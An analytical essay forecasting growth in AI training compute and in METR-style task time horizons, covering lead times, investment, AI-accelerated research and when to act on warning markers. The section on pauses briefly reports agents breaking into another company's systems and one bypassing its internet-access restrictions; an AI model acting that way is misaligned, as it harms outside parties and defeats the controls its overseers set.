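When developers enlarge a model and its training data together, as they usually do, the data needed grows with the square root of compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 20 times as much data as Grok 4. If compute grew fivefold a year until the end of 2030, training would need 84 times as much, and the supply of good text is not growing nearly that fast.

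Developers can reuse text, but the model learns less from each repetition. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* argued that even new text may be repetitive, since descriptions of 10,000 churches may all teach the model the same thing. Another reader replied that the usual formulas for the benefits of scale already account for this.

A shortage of data could threaten the trend by making extra compute less useful, which would give developers less reason to pay for it. They could still use more compute, for example by having models practise on problems with checkable answers, which takes a lot of compute and little new text.

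Communication delays set a firmer limit. Training proceeds in steps, and the chips have to share their results before the next step begins. If each step takes at least half a second, a year-long run can have at most about 63 million steps, however many chips the developer owns. More chips can do more work in each step, but beyond some point enlarging the steps hardly improves the model. Epoch AI's 2024 study calls this the "latency wall". The study also examined limits on power, chips and data, and none of the four ruled out 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

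Distance between sites adds little delay. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel through 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre and back, a small part of a training step that lasts several seconds. Sending enough data over that distance is probably harder.

### Lead times

*Lead time* is the time between planning a new model and releasing it. Epoch AI's September 2025 essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that lead times get longer as projects grow.

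| Investment by one developer | What the developer must wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

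Nobody knows how much money a model a thousand times larger would earn, so investors prefer to pay for a tenfold increase, see how well the resulting model sells and then decide on the next. They wait longer for each result as lead times grow, and the essay's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030, but the longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

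The total delay depends on how the individual delays add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so if each caused a single one-year delay, the date would slip only to about 2032. It slips to 2035 because the delays accumulate. The essay is also inconsistent about the length of each delay, since a later passage mentions eight months per tenfold increase and calls four months plausible.

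More than a year later, the evidence is mixed. The essay projected Hyperion for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it at the start of 2028. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.2-fold rate the essay described as hard to maintain. But the lull in record computing power until late 2027 and the slower growth in planned power are what longer lead times would produce.

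The effect on training may not have arrived yet. The essay said developers could keep training compute growing fivefold for another one or two years by devoting more of their chips to it. The second of those years ends in September 2027.

The argument is strongest for 2030. A training run that needs hundreds of millions of chips would require new factories. These take four to five years to build, so construction must start very soon for them to produce chips by 2030.

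### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The table extends that growth rate. World output is roughly $120 trillion, and the last column assumes it grows 5% a year, including inflation.

| Year | Spending at 77% growth ($ trillion) | Share of world output |
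|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| 2027 | 1.28 | 1.0% |
| 2028 | 2.3 | 1.7% |
| 2029 | 4.0 | 2.9% |
| 2030 | 7.1 | 4.9% |

The chip trend needs nearly this much. If computing power per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, sales of computing power can grow 2.5-fold a year only if spending rises by about 68% a year. So anyone who expects the chip supply to keep growing at its present rate until 2030 is also predicting that these companies, or others, will invest trillions of dollars a year.

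The figure for 2027 does not look impossible for companies of this size, though they would have to find more than $500 billion extra in one year. Later figures depend on how much AI earns. If $7.1 trillion of equipment lasts five years, it has to bring in $1.4 trillion a year above its running costs to pay for itself, and that covers only one year's purchases.

Some financial strain is already visible. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a June 2026 projection that in the third quarter five companies, these four and Oracle, would spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in. They would have to cover the gap by borrowing, selling shares or using their savings. Spending on computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in August, from a study of Anthropic's plans, that finance was unlikely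 to be the immediate obstacle. These findings are compatible because a company with good prospects can borrow for years before lenders refuse to lend more.

Epoch AI's economic model, GATE, implies that the best course is to spend far more than today, investing $25 trillion in AI now, though Epoch AI itself considers this result dubious. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. At 77% annual growth, four companies would together be spending $7 trillion a year by 2030.

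### Pauses, refusals and export controls

Opposition to AI could limit training even if chips, power and money were plentiful. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

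Short pauses barely affect the trend, because compute that grows fivefold a year grows by only 6% in two weeks. A one-year pause would leave the largest run at a fifth of the size the trend predicts, but developers could make up some of that afterwards if construction had continued during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an international pause and assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months. Under that assumption, the first run after a one-year pause could use four times as many chips as the last run before it.

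That assumption is reasonable for a short pause but doubtful for a long one, because investors would be paying for chips whose best use was forbidden. By the companies' accounts, the pauses so far have been voluntary and have lasted weeks. They matter more as evidence that a developer will stop training when its own systems alarm it. This could happen again with larger consequences.

Governments can also restrict construction. Texas, for example, has halted data-centre connections. A halt in only one state will probably only delay developers, because they can build elsewhere or generate their own power. A similar halt across the United States would be far more serious, because most of the largest sites are there.

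American export controls on advanced chips mainly affect where the compute is. They have little effect on the size of the world's largest training run as long as an American company carries it out. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in China, which uses Chinese chips, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Some restricted chips still reach China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, and Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

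### Where the fields disagree

Engineers can estimate how large training runs could feasibly become, economists whether runs of that size would be profitable, political scientists whether governments would allow them, and computer scientists whether they would still produce better models. Their answers for the years after about 2028 conflict.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that the main trends in compute, investment, hardware and energy will probably continue to 2030. It came out in the same month as the essay on lead times, which predicts that growth in compute will slow soon. The report gives most weight to what suppliers could build, while the essay gives most weight to how investors behave when they don't know the returns. The essay's argument about investment is stronger, but so far spending has been closer to what the report predicts.

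The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. It says shortages of data or energy could cause a slowdown, and AI systems that speed up AI research could cause an acceleration. This is a fair summary of expert disagreement, but the report's summary gives no probabilities for the three outcomes, and it concerns what AI can do rather than how much compute developers use.

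Physical capacity is not the binding limit on training compute now, as Sharma (2026) concludes in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, but fivefold annual growth would use it up quickly. Sharma calculates that today's world energy supply could support about 2 × 10²⁵ operations a second if people used all of it for computing. A year at that rate comes to about 6 × 10³² operations. The largest training run would need that many by 2034, or by about 2036 if chips' energy efficiency keeps improving by about 40% a year. Capital spending that grew 77% a year would also exceed world output in about 2036.

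### What to expect by 2028, 2030 and 2040

The table starts from Grok 4 and gives the largest training run, in FLOP, by the end of each year.

| Growth a year | 2028 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold throughout | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³⁷ |
| Fourfold to 2028, 2.5-fold to 2030, then 1.5-fold | 6 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Threefold to 2028, then 1.5-fold | 2 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10³⁰ |

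By the end of 2028, the largest training run will very probably exceed 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the compute of Grok 4. Colossus 2 could perform that much computation in eight months. The most likely figure is between 3 × 10²⁸ and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or growth of three- to fourfold a year. Fivefold annual growth has perhaps a one-in-five chance, because it would require developers to link several of the largest sites. The main risk to this forecast is a long pause in training.

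A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 has roughly even odds. Power and chips would allow it, so the 2024 study still looks sound, but someone would have to decide by about 2028 to pay for the site. Fivefold annual growth until the end of 2030 has perhaps a one-in-twenty chance, because it would require tens of gigawatts for a single run and far more chips than present factories are on course to supply.

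Fivefold growth until 2040 is close to impossible, but the size of the largest run is still very uncertain. The two slower paths in the table differ by a factor of about seven in 2040, and both assume that chips keep improving at about the present rate and that nobody stops the largest runs. Gan discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Automated research and construction could instead push compute well above both paths.

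Confidence is lower for later years because less of what determines compute exists today. Most of the sites that will matter in 2028 are already under construction, and satellites can photograph them. Compute in 2030 depends on investments that companies have yet to make, and compute in 2040 depends on technologies, profits and laws that don't yet exist.

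## Applying the tests to the growth of AI capabilities

Unlike training compute, AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers have to construct one before they can plot a trend. The best-known unit is the *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

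### How METR estimates a time horizon

In the version METR used for most of 2026, each AI attempted up to 228 tasks, mostly in software, from looking up a fact to training a classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, usually for a total of about four attempts per task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks with no usable times, it relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI then tries the tasks repeatedly, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

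METR fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes humans *t* minutes, then

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Here *α* is the AI's ability and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. At 80% the left side is 1.39, so the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/*β*. METR's original paper found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% ones, so *β* is about 0.6. An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then succeed on 77% of four-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour tasks.

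The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure the human labour that the AI replaces, not how long the AI can work alone, and the AI usually finishes much faster (METR, 2026). The 50% success rate mostly describes how many tasks of that length the AI can do, not its chance of success on each one. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, which suggests that an AI usually either succeeds at a task consistently or fails at it consistently.

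### The series and its doubling times

The first five rows below come from a table that METR (2026) published in January.

| AI | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
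| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent AIs by up to 20%, so the January values for those AIs are probably a little high. A larger problem is that the best AIs failed very few of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take humans eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. On its page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

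The doubling time depends on the start date and on the tasks.

| Period | Old set of 170 tasks | New set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest the AIs from before 2023, so the first row uses their old scores in both columns.) Changing the tasks made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The choice of start date affects the measured growth rate more than the change of tasks does. Doubling every 196 days amounts to 3.6-fold growth in a year, while doubling every 89 days amounts to 17-fold growth.

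The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a partial check. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, without converting it to human time. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. The writer Ramez Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which agrees with most estimates made since January.

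On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

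### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption by replacing log₂ *t* with a flexible curve. They fitted the curve to the results of 26 AIs and tested it on tasks they had held back. It predicted success better than METR's straight line on all 12 measures they used.

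The curve is nearly flat for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. These tasks are about equally hard for AIs, so a small gain in ability can move an AI across most of that range. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They found that their estimates of ability, *α*, almost exactly reproduce METR's line once rescaled. So the chart is a good record of steadily growing ability, but its labels in hours are less reliable.

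The relationship between a task's length and its difficulty matters most for forecasts. The tasks in the study take people at most about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty changes with length beyond that. If difficulty levels off again, time horizons could jump from a week to several months with little gain in ability. They could equally stall while ability keeps growing, if difficulty rises steeply.

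### From 16 hours to a work-year

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. A year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7 doublings from 16 hours. The table starts from Mythos in March 2026.

| Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | late April 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

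The three doubling times give dates for reaching a time horizon of one work-year that differ by up to almost two and a half years. Starting from 16 hours, they project horizons of about 61, 43 and 28 hours by September. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week, or 40 hours, is closest to the second projection. The comparison is rough, because the 16 hours was a lower bound and the week comes from a different set of tasks.

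Each milestone comes later at 80% reliability. Naam gives Mythos an 80% horizon of four hours. Reaching a work-year would take nine more doublings. At four months each, that would take three years, until March 2029.

### The S-curve that levelled off too soon

In 2025, METR fitted an S-curve to its data and found a turning point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani repeated the fit with newer data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They used 15 leading AIs, the latest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and found a turning point of 6 June 2025, already in the past.

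Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons themselves, so their S-curve only had to pass near the last few points to have a low error.

Ge and colleagues also gave a reason to expect growth to slow. In their second model, an AI's horizon is the product of base ability and reasoning, each of which follows an S-curve. Base ability comes from larger models and more data, while reasoning is a skill that developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The fitted turning points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They proved that a product of such curves can grow rapidly until the last turning point has passed, and then levels off. Growth would continue only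 if a new breakthrough took over, as jets did from propellers.

Their paper does not state the ceiling of the simple S-curve, but we can estimate it because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. On the old tasks, which they used, o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 scored 109 in July. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes at the turning point on 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

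METR tested later AIs on the new set of tasks. Among the AIs it scored on both sets, the change raised GPT-5's score the most, by 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55%, to about 320 minutes, is therefore a generous allowance for the change.

| AI | Horizon | Tasks | Horizon as a multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | old | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | old | 1.4 |
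| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 720 minutes | new | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 960 minutes | new | at least 3 |

Opus 4.5's score was weak evidence by itself, because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes and included the ceiling. But METR had published that score before the paper came out. Mythos then exceeded the ceiling by far too much for the change of tasks to explain.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the paper first place in a "hall of fame" of misidentified S-curves. This is a little harsh, because Ge and colleagues said they meant to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They were also right that early data cannot show where growth will level off. But they also concluded that the increase is plateauing or possibly linear, and their disclaimer does not excuse that claim.

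METR's original exponential was also much too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have given a time horizon of about four hours by March 2026, or under seven hours after the same allowance for the new tasks, but Mythos's was at least 16 hours.

The pace could still slow later. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argued that the fast pace came from reinforcement learning and would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Developers can increase spending on it quickly while that share is small, but eventually it can grow only as fast as total compute spending. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than January's 89 days, though still much shorter than seven months.

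### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues explain why horizons might depend so heavily on compute. In their model, an AI's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute as well. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *E* is the compute for experiments, then

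d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*¹⁻ᵇ*E*ᶜ,

where *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and *c* how much extra experiments help. After a while, *A* grows at *c*/*b* times the growth rate of *E*. Both sources of progress then rise in proportion to compute, and so does the growth rate of the horizon.

As a check, they compared AIs of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute roughly in line with the model, with some levelling off at the top. They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date for a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033.

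Both dates now look too late because they start from the seven-month trend. Suppose instead that horizons double every four months while compute grows fivefold a year, after which compute follows the middle path in the forecast of training runs.

| Growth of compute | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 4 months |
| Fourfold, until the end of 2028 | 4.6 months |
| 2.5-fold, 2029 and 2030 | 7 months |
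| 1.5-fold, after 2030 | 16 months |

On this path, the trend reaches a work-year in November 2028, only four months later than without a slowdown. Limits on compute would matter much more for later milestones.

The model fits recent data poorly, however. Training compute has grown at about the same rate since 2020, but horizons have grown much faster since 2024 than before, so something besides compute must have changed. Possible explanations include reinforcement learning and AI that helps to develop its successors. Whitfill and colleagues exclude the latter by assuming that research is limited by compute for experiments, not by labour.

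### AI research that speeds itself up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is the most detailed outside study of this question so far. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal test scores, training data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of capability since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that the pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

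METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused this, and estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, of the extra 0.9, AI contributed about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. Anthropic has set itself a threshold at the point where AI help compresses two years of progress into one, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better one.)

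Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Infobae, the report also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the latest AI made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

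Naam offers another explanation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which is that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the change. The public data partly support him, since the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a nearly constant rate since 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, but there are only three of them.

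A doubling would be important even if it went no further. Whether it goes further depends on bottlenecks. Suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of research work by a factor of *k*, and the rest takes as long as before. Research as a whole then runs

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, infinitely fast AI could only double their speed. If they spend a tenth of it waiting, the limit is tenfold.

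In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) applies this kind of reasoning by dividing the feedback into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. As with the battery makers, the loop speeds up by itself only if the links are strong enough when multiplied together. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. A doubling that has already happened also rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. But a shortage of compute could still limit research a little later, and he says an explosion of progress is far from inevitable. His argument depends on METR being right that AI labour caused the speed-up. Otherwise, the speed-up would be weak evidence of how much labour can achieve.

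The developers' own measures are mixed. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own AIs to rate the work. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

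METR's November update included some tasks that a program cannot easily mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AIs to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The AIs also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next requires similar judgement, and reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm. If people still have to make those choices, that step could become the slow part of the loop.

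### From the measure to the world

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program to mark the answer, while most jobs have neither. The 2025 paper found that AIs did much worse on messier tasks. Naam has since compared horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work by their own staff.

| Company | 80% horizon on real work | Benchmark-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 times longer, about 9 hours |
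| Google | 9 minutes | 41 times longer, about 6 hours |

Naam arrived at the 16 minutes after adjusting upward for unclear or impossible requests and for faulty tools. METR expected some gap, because it times skilled programmers who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. The actual gaps are several times larger than that.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would follow the benchmarks about 20 months behind. That would delay the large change but not prevent it. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. His evidence for the size of the gap is better than his evidence for its growth. Five months is a short period, and staff choose which tasks to give an AI. If they hand over harder problems as the AIs improve, the success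 rate at a given task length will rise more slowly than ability.

Even when AI speeds up a job, the final output may rise much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan in September 2026, but software releases had risen by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose 1.3-fold, the bottleneck formula implies that coding was about 36% of the work of releasing software. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and persuading people to use it.

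Many economists expect the whole economy to behave like this. In their models, tasks complement one another, so the tasks AI cannot do come to limit output and take up a growing share of costs. The models' results depend heavily on which tasks AI will never be able to do cheaply. If AI later learns to do the remaining 64% of the work of releasing software, the limit disappears.

Adoption is also growing much more slowly than horizons. In an American census survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate it would double in a little over two years, while horizons that double every four months would grow about 100-fold in that time. McKinsey found in August that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37%. Firms need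 time to reorganise, so these numbers are better evidence about the next few years than about 2040.

### The fast and slow forecasts

Several people who follow AI closely became much more alarmed in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, saying that an intelligence explosion seems likely in 2027 "after all". In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve their successors faster and faster until they far surpassed humans. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI safety community still expect the worst risks to be a few years away.

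Those who expect AI capabilities to keep growing quickly have a serious case. The length of the tasks AI can complete has kept doubling every few months, and a curve that predicted it would level off proved wrong almost immediately. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had thought hard about the question, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's estimate was about double. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it said it was not confident of this.

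The forecast of an explosion depends above all on two assumptions about the driver. The feedback has to keep getting stronger as the easy parts of research run out, and skill at checkable tasks has to carry over into judgement. METR's time horizons are not direct evidence for either assumption. If the trend is extrapolated to a horizon of one work-year, it implies only that an AI could complete about half of the year-long tasks on a test of this kind.

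Forecasters who expect slow progress start with evidence from outside benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, was 2050, on a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform most professionals in nearly every mainly non-physical occupation. The best evidence for a date that late is that AI's time horizon is hours on benchmarks but minutes on real work. Small gains in software releases and profits and the expected slowdown in compute growth also support it.

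Their case depends on nobody finding a way round the limits soon. The forecasts for solar power failed because they made the same assumption. The institute itself says that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A 2050 date leaves 23 years for AI to improve at judgement, and even a trend that doubled once a year would grow eight-million-fold in that time.

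Both sides can accept every measurement in this dispute. They disagree about whether AI will automate the remaining human work in research and business as it did coding, and fitting a curve to METR's data cannot settle that.

### What to expect by 2028

There is perhaps an 85% chance that the 50% horizon on tasks like METR's will reach a work-month by the end of 2027. Starting from a working week in September 2026, the horizon would have to double only twice in 16 months, and even the old pace of one doubling every seven months would be enough.

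There is a slightly better than even chance that, by the end of 2028, AI systems will be able to complete tasks that take a person a year of work. To get there, the length of the tasks they can complete would have to double every five months, through a range of lengths where we don't know how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty. The result may also be impossible to confirm, since timing four people on a single year-long task takes four years of labour.

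Real work is harder to forecast. For AI to complete a full day's task 80% of the time at a company like OpenAI, the 16-minute task length would have to double five times. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance of that by the end of 2028, because task length would have to grow as fast as it has on benchmarks, and Naam found a slower pace.

There is perhaps a one-in-ten chance of an intelligence explosion in 2027. The feedback loop in which AIs help improve AI would have to strengthen within about a year, despite the AIs' weak judgement and the need for experiments, and developers would have to allow it to continue.

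## Acting now or watching for warning markers

Someone who thinks a large change has a one-in-three chance of happening has to decide what to do before knowing whether it will happen. Hanson's usual advice is to prepare and watch for *markers* instead of taking big measures immediately. A marker is a threshold for something observable, set in advance, that shows a small change is becoming a large one when it is crossed.

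Suppose a city council fears that one company, which now owns 1% of the city's homes, will buy up most of the rest. The council could ban it now from buying any more. Or it could announce that it will impose the ban if the company reaches 5%, and draft the law in the meantime. If the company stops at 2%, the council has wasted only the work of drafting the law.

### Do worried people mean it?

Hanson doubts the sincerity of many alarms about the distant future because few people invest much in it. Yet $1,000 invested at 5% a year after inflation becomes about $131,500 in a century.

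One reader of his post called this a leap of logic, and there are good reasons to agree. Savings won't help with some disasters, because a bond would be worthless if civilisation collapsed. One person's savings also make little difference to a shared problem. Someone might gladly pay $100 a year towards preventing it if everyone else had to pay too, but see no point in paying alone.

Another reader argued that even people who care only about their grandchildren should look far ahead, because the grandchildren may live for a very long time and will have a distant future of their own to care about.

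Hanson's doubt applies more strongly to people who want others to bear the cost. But whether they would accept their own share is a better test than how much they have saved.

### Reasons to act early

Some changes, such as the extinction of a species, can't be reversed the way a council can lift a ban on buying homes. A marker that appears only as the last few animals die comes too late to help prevent the extinction.

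Uncertainty can also be a reason for caution, as one of Hanson's critics insisted, if harm grows faster than the change that causes it. If harm equals the square of the change, a change that is certain to be 2 units does 4 units of harm. A change that is equally likely to be 0 or 4 units still averages 2 units, but it does 8 units of harm on average. If harm is proportional to the change, uncertainty doesn't affect the average harm.

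The best-known argument for acting early comes from Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*. By the time people discover a technology's bad social effects, it is often too deeply embedded to control easily. Yet in Collingridge's words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism*, 2018). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

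A technology gets harder to control partly because people adjust their lives and businesses to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping the technology emerge and obstruct later controls. Petrol station owners, for example, gained a great deal of political influence as they grew from a single business into an industry.

Collingridge thought people should put less effort into predicting a technology's effects and more into keeping the ability to change it later, by making decisions that are flexible and easy to reverse or correct. He did not conclude that governments should restrict new technologies on suspicion. In Volokh's example of street cameras, voters added face recognition because the city had already paid for the cameras. If the city had leased them for two years instead, the voters who objected to the expense could have got rid of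 them when the lease ended.

The dilemma also does not apply at every stage. There is often a period when a problem's effects are already visible and controlling it is still practical. A good marker shows that this period has begun.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting is valuable when it brings information that could change the decision. For example, a coastal town might find slightly more salt in its wells each year. There is a 30% chance that the rise will continue and ruin the water supply, which would cost the town $100 million. A pipeline from inland would prevent that loss and costs $20 million today.

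In five years, measurements will show whether the rise is continuing. The pipeline will cost $25 million by then, and if the rise is real, the salt will already have done $5 million of damage.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Build now | $20 million |
| Never build | $30 million |
| Wait, and build only if the rise continues | $9 million |
| Wait, learn nothing, and build anyway | $26.5 million |

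The third figure is 30% of $30 million. Waiting saves $11 million on average, because the town probably won't need the pipeline. But if the town learns nothing from the measurements, waiting only makes the pipeline more expensive. Hanson's case for delaying work on AI also depends partly on people knowing more later.

The example has assumed that the warning arrives in time. If salt can spread suddenly and ruin the wells for good, the town may find out only when it is too late to build. Let *q* be the chance of this happening if the rise is real. Waiting then costs, in millions of dollars,

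0.3 × [30(1 − *q*) + 100*q*] = 9 + 21*q*.

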